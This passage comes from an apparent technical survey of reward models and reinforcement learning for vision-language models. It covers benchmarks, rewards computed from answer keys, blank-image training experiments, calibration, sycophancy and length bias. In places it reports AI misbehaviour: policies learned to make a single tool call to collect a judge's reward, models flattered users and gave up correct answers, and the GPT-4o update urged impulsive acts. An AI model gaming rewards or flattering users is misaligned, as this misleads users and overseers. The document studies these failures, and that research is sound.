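This 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a model trained only on the same image and video preferences, without written reasoning. Most of the gain came from text. The score fell to 68.8% without the first stage, but only to 72.6% without the last stage, which is the only one to use labelled preferences with real images.

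It is less clear what kind of judgment carried over. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores rose by 18 points on general questions and by less than 4 on hallucination. In the 4-billion-parameter version, they rose by 6 points on general questions and by 15 on hallucination. Only the first pattern matches what one would expect from the BaseReward results. The method also scored lower on this benchmark than BaseReward, which averaged 80.9% over the same three categories but used far more labelled image data.

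The same reward model also judges answers about videos, generated images, and generated videos. On video questions it chose the better answer 85.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the model without the text stages. On two tests of generated videos, the figure rose from 68.3% to 81.4% and from 78.2% to 80.1%. None of the reward models in this section takes sound as input. A developer could transcribe a recording and use a text reward model, but that model could not check whether an answer described the speaker's tone correctly. Checking single claims, as in RLAIF-V, should work for sound if the checking model can process audio.

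### Whether a better score gives a better policy

A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still give a poor reward during reinforcement learning. The benchmark contains fixed pairs of answers, often written by several different models. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank answers from a single policy, which are more alike, and training keeps moving the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

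Zhang and colleagues tested this with two reward models that the benchmarks rank in opposite orders. BaseReward scores higher than R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench (82.2% to 71.9%), but R1-Reward scores higher on Multimodal RewardBench (82.2% to 72.8%). They used each to train the same 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The table shows five of the nine results; higher is better in every column.

| Reward | Hallucination | MMBench | Conversation (LLaVA-Bench) | Conversation (WildVision) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
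|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |

The paper describes BaseReward as superior on every test, but its own figures show BaseReward ahead on seven of the nine and slightly behind on MMBench and MathVista. Of VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, only VL-RewardBench predicted the better policy in this case, perhaps because R1-Reward's lead on Multimodal RewardBench comes largely from safety and code, which none of the nine tests measures. Most of the differences are small, and two reward models are too few to show that one benchmark is generally the better guide. Both rewards also lowered the mathematics score, while a reward computed from known answers raised it.

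A developer can narrow the choice by looking at the benchmark category closest to the intended use, such as hallucination for a model that will describe photos. The developer should then train a small policy with each remaining candidate and have people check the claims in its answers against the images. The LLaVA-RLHF results showed that a general quality rating is not enough.

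## Reinforcement learning on visual tasks with checkable answers

A policy trained hard enough against a learned reward model will learn to produce answers that the model scores too highly. When a task has a known correct result, a program can instead compute the reward from an answer key. This works for tasks such as counting the jars on a shelf, reading the text on a receipt or locating a mug in a photo. The reward takes little compute and stays accurate even when the policy starts to produce unfamiliar answers.

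Many requests have no single correct answer, and an answer key cannot show whether a description is too long. Recent systems therefore use checkable rewards where they can and judgments of quality for the rest. For *Kimi K2.5*, programs scored most visual tasks, while generative reward models scored qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the model's output.

### Scoring boxes, text and counts

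For a multiple-choice question, the reward can be 1 or 0. Many visual tasks need a graded reward, because a box drawn around an object is almost never exactly right. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box and the model's box are both 10 by 10 pixels, but the model's is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 50 square pixels and cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so the score is 0.33. With boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, the same 5-pixel error gives 0.90, so an error of a given size lowers the score much more for small objects.

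If a photo contains several mugs, the reward must also account for missed mugs and extra boxes. The Kimi Team used an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's boxes that are right with the share of the real objects it found. Each matched pair of boxes counts in proportion to its overlap. In the usual form of this score, if there are two mugs and the model draws three boxes, two of which match with overlaps of 0.33 and 0.80, the score is 2 × 1.13 / (3 + 2) = 0.45. Without the third box it would be 0.57, so unmatched boxes lower the reward.

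| Task | How Kimi K2.5's training scored it |
|---|---|
| Drawing boxes | F1 score based on overlap |
| Pointing at objects | F1 score, with less credit the further a point is from its target |
| Outlining a shape | Overlap of the two filled-in areas |
| Reading text | Edit distance, adjusted for length |
| Counting | Absolute difference from the correct number |
| Visual puzzles | A language model's check of the answer |

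Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the correct text. If a receipt reads "TOTAL 48.50" and the model writes "TOTAL 43.50", one character in eleven is wrong. A reward of one minus the error rate would be 0.91, even though the model got the only important number wrong. A developer who cares about totals would have to score them separately.

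For counting, a graded reward helps most when every answer is wrong. If there are 50 jars and the policy answers 48, 45 and 30, a reward for exact answers would be zero each time, and the policy would learn nothing. With a reward based on the absolute errors, which are 2, 5 and 20, the policy can learn that 48 is better than 30. But a policy that guesses a typical number of jars for a shelf of that size will also get partial credit without counting.

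### How the Qwen Team chose its questions

GRPO and similar methods need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, so much of the procedure in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* consists of choosing questions. The team collected tasks whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, code, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects. For each question with an image or video, an early version of the largest model wrote 16 answers, and the team dropped the question if all 16 were wrong.

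This filter removes questions that are too hard for the model, and probably many with wrong answer keys, but it also removes some useful ones. A model that gets a question right 5% of the time has a 44% chance of getting it wrong 16 times in a row. Training on the remaining questions will mostly make the model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally.

Next, the team ran short trials of reinforcement learning on each task and removed data sources that seemed to offer little room for improvement. This left about 30,000 questions, some with images and some with text only. Before training each model in the family, the team sampled 16 answers to every question from that model and dropped questions with a pass rate above 90% (15 or 16 correct answers). Small models were therefore trained on some questions that were too easy for large ones. Each training batch had a fixed proportion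 of questions from each task, and the reward included a penalty for answering in a different language from the prompt.

A general stage followed, covering captions, documents, everyday questions about images, and reading clocks. Rules checked what a program can verify reliably, such as whether an answer followed a required format. For the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text model Qwen3 compared the answer with a reference. A model judge can accept "half past four" when the reference is "4:30", while a strict rule would mark it wrong. To reflect human preferences that have no answer key, this stage also rewarded helpfulness and suitable style in open-ended answers.

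The team also used the general stage to correct unwanted behaviours. Some, such as endless repetition or switching language mid-answer, are so rare that ordinary prompts would hardly ever produce an example to penalise. The team therefore collected prompts known to trigger them, so that the penalties were frequent enough to have an effect.

### One tool call to collect the reward

The Qwen Team also trained models to work on an image with tools, for example by enlarging a region before answering. At first, the team used two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one from a model that judged whether the policy had interpreted the tool's output properly and reasoned coherently from it. In early experiments, the policies learned to make a single tool call however complex the task, because one call was enough to earn the second reward and further calls added work and chances for mistakes.

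In response, the team had Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimate how many calls each task should take, and added a reward for coming close to that number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes this as a way to make the policy adapt its tool use to the task, but gives no figures for tool use before and after the change. The new reward is also only a proxy, because a policy could reach the target with calls that contribute nothing, and the estimate may be wrong for a given image. To test whether the extra calls help, the team could have checked whether accuracy falls when those calls return a blank image.

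### Kimi K2.5's objective

The Kimi Team's method resembles GRPO in comparing each answer with the average for its question. Training maximises the average over questions x of:

(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ Clip(ρᵢⱼ, α, β) · (r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x)) − τ (ln ρᵢⱼ)² ]

Here r(x, yⱼ) is the reward of answer j, and r̄(x) is the mean reward of all answers to the same question. ρᵢⱼ is the PPO probability ratio for token i of answer j. N is the total number of tokens, and α, β and τ are settings.

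Unlike GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in a graded reward remain small. PPO's clipping still lets the reward correct a token whose probability has moved the wrong way, but in *Kimi K2.5* the reward stops pushing a token in either direction once its ratio leaves the permitted range. The team found this clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. One reason is that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the differences add up. The squared term discourages large steps away from the version of the model that generated the answers, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF ties the policy to its starting point.

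After its text-only fine-tuning, the model sometimes ignored images, so the visual training used tasks that required them. The model had to locate and count objects, read charts and documents, and solve science and mathematics problems that the team had filtered for dependence on the picture. Scores on four visual benchmarks rose as training continued. The team also used successful answers for further fine-tuning. In the later joint stage, it grouped tasks by ability, such as reasoning or coding, and mixed text and images within each group.

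### Better scores on text

The Kimi Team tested the model on three text benchmarks before and after the visual training:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

The team concludes that visual training improves text performance, and suggests that practice in counting and reading documents made the model less uncertain on similar text questions. The training did no visible harm to text abilities, although training on images has often lowered text scores. The gain on MMLU-Pro is unlikely to be chance because the test has about 12,000 questions, but the gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four of its 198 questions.

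But this is one training run, with no matched run on text alone, so we can't tell how much the images helped, if at all. Reinforcement learning on any set of hard problems with checkable answers might have raised the scores by as much, for example by teaching the model to work more carefully. Isolating the effect of the images would require a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same number of training steps, on text problems of similar difficulty.

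### Training without the pictures

Several 2026 studies suggest that much of the benefit of visual reinforcement learning depends little on visual information. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems. In some runs, they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from a different problem. They tested all the models with the correct images on four mathematics benchmarks. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with plain grey images and tested on held-out problems from the same geometry collection.

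| Study | Model size | Images in training | Share of the normal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 3B | Grey | 52% |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | Grey | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3B | Blank | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3B | From other problems | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Blank | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | From other problems | 127% |

The last figure looks absurd because it comes from small gains. Normal training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 50.9 to 53.5, and training on the wrong diagrams raised it to 54.2. The difference between the two results could easily be noise. The broader pattern is more reliable, since two groups found it independently and the 3-billion-parameter result from Ye and colleagues is an average over three runs.

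Geometry problems often state part of the diagram in words, so a model without the picture occasionally reaches the right answer by reasoning or guessing, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before. Learning to present answers in the expected form does not seem to explain all of the improvement. When Ye and colleagues looked only at questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, training without images still recovered about half of the gain.

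The models trained without images still used images when they were available at test time. With the test images removed, no version gained more than five points over the untrained model. Training without images apparently helped the models use visual information they could already extract, probably by improving their reasoning.

Normal training also improves scores most when the picture matters least. On MathVerse, a benchmark that presents problems with varying amounts of text, GRPO raised the larger model's score by 5.0 points on the versions with the most text and by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the others. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) likewise found, across several models and algorithms, that models gained less from reinforcement learning when more of their errors came from perception. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that visual ability did not improve steadily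 from one training stage to the next, even though benchmark scores rose.

Long training can even make a model worse at reading images. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps with the real diagrams. Accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to about 44%. They also gave the model pairs of coordinate plots that differed in only one fact and asked for the coordinate of a named point. A pair counted only if both answers were right, so a model that ignored the plots would score zero. This score fell from 45.5% to about 41% in both runs, a decline that the geometry score alone would not have revealed. The larger model did not show this loss in a shorter run with a frozen encoder.

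When a question comes with several images, testing a model without any of them doesn't show whether the question requires more than one. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested 23 models with no images, one image and all the images. A single image typically provided 78% of the improvement that all the images together brought over text alone on the questions *ASTERISM* excluded from its benchmark, and 18% on those it kept. Rewarding a model for answering questions like the excluded ones would teach it little about comparing images.

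### Questions that cannot be answered without looking

The experiments with missing images show that a model can often earn the reward without seeing the image, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning can improve how well it sees. To test this, Ye and colleagues built tasks that can't be solved without the image. A program draws labelled points on a coordinate plot, and the question might ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The text doesn't give that point's name or position. In a second plot, the point is shifted sideways, so the same question has a different answer.

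They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on 2,880 such prompts, with 8 or 12 points per plot, and tested it on new plots with 20 points. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 steps, with four runs of each kind, models trained on the real plots scored 35 percentage points higher than those trained on grey images, which had barely improved.

Another version kept the plots but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model earned nearly perfect reward during training, but when it later had to rely on the plot alone, it gained only 12 points, compared with 32 when trained without captions. This is direct evidence that a shortcut reduces what a model learns from the same images and reward.

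The vision encoder was frozen, so each plot produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The language model had become better at finding the relevant information in them. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using probes, small classifiers that test what information a layer's vectors contain. During reinforcement learning, the probes' accuracy hardly changed in the vision encoder but rose in the middle and final layers of the language model.

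It is less certain how far the skill extends. It carried over to other tasks with coordinate plots, where accuracy on pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but results on tables and on a different style of plot changed by at most five points. Nobody has yet shown the same effect with photographs. Training only on the artificial plots also lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mix that was one-third plots avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the gain in finding points, so a developer could add such tasks to a normal training set with little downside.

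### Giving credit for correct observations

Even when a question requires the image, a reward for the final answer doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly afterwards. Suppose a model correctly reads two bars in a chart as 40 and 25, but gets 25 instead of 15 when it subtracts them. GRPO makes the whole answer less likely, including the correct readings. If the model misreads both bars by the same amount, it gets the right difference, and training reinforces the misreading.

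Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a separate model to list the exact phrases in an answer that contradict the image. For the tokens in those phrases, they changed the advantage A to:

A′ = A − α|A|

With α at 0.5, the advantage of a false phrase falls from +1 to +0.5 in a successful answer and from −1 to −1.5 in a failed one. All other tokens keep their original advantage. Compared with plain GRPO, the correction raised the 3-billion-parameter model's results by about 4% on finding small objects, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception tests. The researchers applied it only to perception tasks, so the improvement in mathematics suggests that reading diagrams more accurately helped there too. The method still relies on a learned judge, which can miss errors or flag correct phrases.

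The correction lowers the advantage of false observations but doesn't protect true ones in failed answers. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that giving more weight to image-related tokens would make this worse, because a correct reading in a failed answer would receive a larger penalty. Their method compares the network's internal vectors for tokens in successful and failed answers. Tokens in a failed answer that resemble those in successful answers get a smaller share of the penalty. The average score over six benchmarks was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than with the same training without the reweighting. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, training without the reweighting lowered one model's score from 48.8 to 44.6, while training with it raised the score to 49.6. Most of the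 six benchmarks test mathematics, so the averages don't show how much of the gain came from better perception of the images.

A more direct approach is to reward perception by itself. In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) had a model describe the parts of an image relevant to a question, without answering it. A text-only language model then tried to answer from the description. The first model received a reward if that answer was correct, with deductions for repetition and no reward for descriptions that gave the answer away. If the question is which of two mugs is fuller, the description has to include the level in each. Because the text-only model can also guess correctly, the researchers favoured questions that are hard to answer without the picture. They report consistent gains for a 2-billion-parameter model on tests that depend on visual detail.

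This reward does not ensure that the model will use what it has described. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, argue that a model can describe an image correctly and then ignore that description when it reasons. They add a few complete answers from a stronger model to each group, keep only the correct ones, and give more weight to the tokens that the policy found least likely. They report better results than with the usual rewards. Some of that improvement may come from imitating the stronger model rather than from connecting the reasoning more closely to the image.

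### Elementary errors in current models

The strongest current models still make mistakes on images that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, 316 of them with images. The questions came in groups of four close variants. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each group, and at least one earlier model had failed each question. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

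Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. Errors about a position, direction or path in an image made up 31%, and miscounting made up 23%. Many counts were only slightly off, often because objects overlapped, such as keys on a ring. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon got 72% when it repeated the work. The two agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Both were among the models tested, and people only spot-checked the labels, so the exact percentage is less certain than the finding that perception caused most of the wrong answers.

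Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A group counted as solved only if the model got all four variants right on each of four tries, so a model that is right 99% of the time on independent tries would pass only 85% of the groups.

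People showed the opposite pattern. On a larger set of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%. The models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which also uses only questions that people can solve, found a larger gap between people and models. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of its 2,876 visual questions within three tries.

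These results concern reasoning at the time of answering, and the companies have not published enough about their training to link the errors to particular rewards. But the results fit the experiments on smaller models, in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning more readily than perception. The gap is also narrowing in some cases, with GPT-6.2 Astra solving 90.2% of the vision groups and 98.3% of the mathematical ones. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so a model that can enlarge part of an image might do better in practice.

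## How feedback training changes a model's behaviour

The cleanest way to find out how feedback training changes a model is to give the model the same tests before and after training. A comparison of two products would also reflect differences in their size, data and pre-training.

### GPT-4 before and after

In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. Its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and many of the larger changes were on short exams. The drop from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics, for example, was four questions out of 30. The fall from 77.9% to 74.7% in medical knowledge is harder to attribute to chance, because that exam has 1,080 questions.

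The prompts included solved examples, so even the pre-trained model could tell that it should answer. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of asking them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The nearly equal scores therefore reflect knowledge and reasoning, and are little evidence of how useful each version would be to someone typing in a request. Feedback training had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several benchmarks, so it could have done the same here.

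RLHF changed GPT-4's performance much more on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it was much better. The trained model rejects, for example, the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI didn't check whether the feedback data contained questions from the test, so training on them could explain part of the gain.

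The pre-trained model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training made this match significantly worse.

### Calibration

A calibration plot shows how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. On a plot with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side, these answers form a point at 90 across and 70 up. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. This point is 20 percentage points below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all groups of answers:

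ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If the model also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and gets 180 right, the second gap is zero and the error is 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Pre-training favours good calibration because misplaced confidence increases its loss. In the example, lowering confidence in the first group from 90% to 70% would cut the average loss on whether an answer is right from 0.76 to 0.61. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pre-training finds easy improvements like this one if the model can predict what kind of answer it is about to give. Rewarding correct answers works against calibration because it favours always giving the most likely answer. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has 30%, a policy that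 always gives the first earns an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a policy that gives them in those proportions.

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. They then compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pre-trained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and that model after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Writing out the reasoning first also worsened calibration on mathematics, even without any post-training, so a comparison of a model before and after post-training has to keep the style of answer the same.

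In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the loss of calibration in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. Without the chat format, the error rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B. These figures cover all of post-training, so unlike the Mistral comparison, they don't separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning.

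Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the same models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence level requires no training and lowered the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

Other remedies change the model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models that had already been through RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Calibration error on similar questions fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose slightly. Temperature scaling, which takes less compute, divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number before the softmax. This spreads the probabilities out without changing the top answer. It left errors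 of 0.06–0.11 on similar questions, but on a different test it did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models. The researchers chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so other models may gain less.

Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state its confidence q after each answer, and gave it the reward:

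R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.45 on average and stating 70% earns 0.49. The penalty is deliberately squared, because under a logarithmic penalty a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, more than an answer with an even chance of being right, which would earn at best −0.19 on average.

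The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
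| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Both errors in the middle row equal one minus the accuracy, as they would if the model claimed 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward almost eliminated the error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy, and about halved it elsewhere. A pre-trained model can compute well-calibrated probabilities and still write down poorly calibrated percentages, as in the first row.

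Reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence misleading before it reasons but leave it useful afterwards. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems by different methods and calculated confidence from the token probabilities. Given one problem it would solve and one it wouldn't, the reinforcement learning version had higher confidence on the first only 32% of the time before it began reasoning, compared with 50% by chance. Its confidence over the finished reasoning was useful, since keeping only the most confident 10% of answers before a majority vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the supervised version's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. Developers should therefore measure confidence at the point where their product will use it.

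The way developers score models adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Good calibration wouldn't eliminate false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for calibrated pre-trained models.

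### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for feedback on texts that the user claimed to like or dislike, challenged the assistants' answers, suggested wrong answers in the question, and attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants were sycophantic in all four tests. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

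To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs using 23 features, then fitted a model that predicted the labellers' choices from those features. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. But a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. When the researchers optimised answers more strongly against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

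All five assistants had already gone through feedback training, so these tests couldn't show how sycophantic the models were before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) made that comparison with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. In the first test, a user disputes correct answers about mathematics and medicine with increasingly elaborate arguments. In the second, the user states a view and asks for the model's. The third scores the model's advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and unquestioning acceptance of the user's assumptions. The table averages the three models' sycophancy scores.

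| Test | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Gives sycophantic advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in the second and third tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of a model with a test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that used checkable rewards.

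This result weakens the usual explanation but doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other models often write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and if those models learned sycophancy from human ratings, the examples could pass it on. The results may also depend on whose preferences a developer uses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed three preference datasets and found that people chose somewhat more validating answers on average, but often when agreement was appropriate. This preference varied by subject and by how the developers had collected the labels.

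### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings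 contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures what users like is badly suited to detecting sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

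### Testing for sycophancy, with and without images

The wording of a test can change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the bare question "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers on an average of 46% of classification tasks. It also cites evidence that models respond differently to a user's questions than to a user's assertions.

A model that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake. A fair test therefore challenges both right and wrong answers and compares how often the model changes each kind. If it changes 46% of both, being challenged hasn't helped it identify the wrong ones.

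*Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes a benchmark called PENDULUM, which tests whether a model will accept a user's claim over what an image shows. It asks questions about an image and follows them with text that contradicts the image. For example, if a photo shows a kitchen with an empty stove, the user might insist that there is a kettle on it.

Questions with a false premise are a milder version of the same test. The small Bunny model improved most on these questions when mDPO trained it to respond differently to real and altered images. This suggests that some apparent sycophancy about images is weak use of the image, because a model that barely uses the image has little basis for contradicting the user.

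### Loss of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. The RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, report that each stage from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation further reduced variety on NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model can give. Larger models can also give less varied answers than smaller ones.

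Training a model only to maximise reward can make it almost stop giving the less popular of two answers. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and also consider it the cause of overconfidence. On a multiple-choice question, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one answer will do so whether or not that answer is right.

The collapse is easy to see when the correct distribution is known. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Models can also correctly state that a biased coin lands on heads 70% of the time and then fail to produce heads at that rate. But neither example includes a test of the same model before post-training, and people favour 7 too, so some of the bias may come from the pre-training text.

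Some of the variety a model loses in feedback training consists of unusable answers. For example, a pre-trained model might write ten different openings for a story, of which only four make sense, while the trained model writes ten sensible openings of three kinds. The number of different openings falls from ten to three, but the number of different usable openings falls only from four to three. The second comparison is more informative for someone who wants ideas for a story.

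### Length and formatting

Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, so a model's gain in preference ratings can partly reflect length. In the summarization experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, most of the gain remained after they corrected for length, but they supervised their labellers closely.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of preference data and found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward during RLHF. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Either training with the original reward models had mostly made answers longer, or the judges in the final test also favoured longer answers, or both.

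A developer can correct for length by fitting a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term:

P(new answer preferred) = σ( a + b · Δ )

Here Δ is the difference in length, b is the fitted effect of length, and a is the advantage when the two answers are equally long. Suppose the new model wins 65% of comparisons with answers that are always 100 words longer, and b is 0.3 per 100 words. The log-odds of 65% are 0.62, and subtracting 0.3 leaves an a of 0.32, which corresponds to a 58% win rate at equal length. About half of the 15-point lead over an even split remains. To estimate b, the developer also needs comparisons with other length differences.

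The same formula can include differences in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. But the correction can go too far when an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, since part of the preference for length is then a preference for better content.

### New abilities or existing ones

GPT-4's exam results are consistent with OpenAI's earlier inference from InstructGPT that post-training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. That view is in question again because reinforcement learning for reasoning, which became widespread after GPT-4, uses checkable rewards and often much more compute.

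Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For example, a pre-trained model might solve each of two problems in 2% of tries. Training might then raise its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lower it to zero on the second.

| | Pre-trained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average with 1 try | 2% | 30% |
| Average with 128 tries | 92% | 50% |

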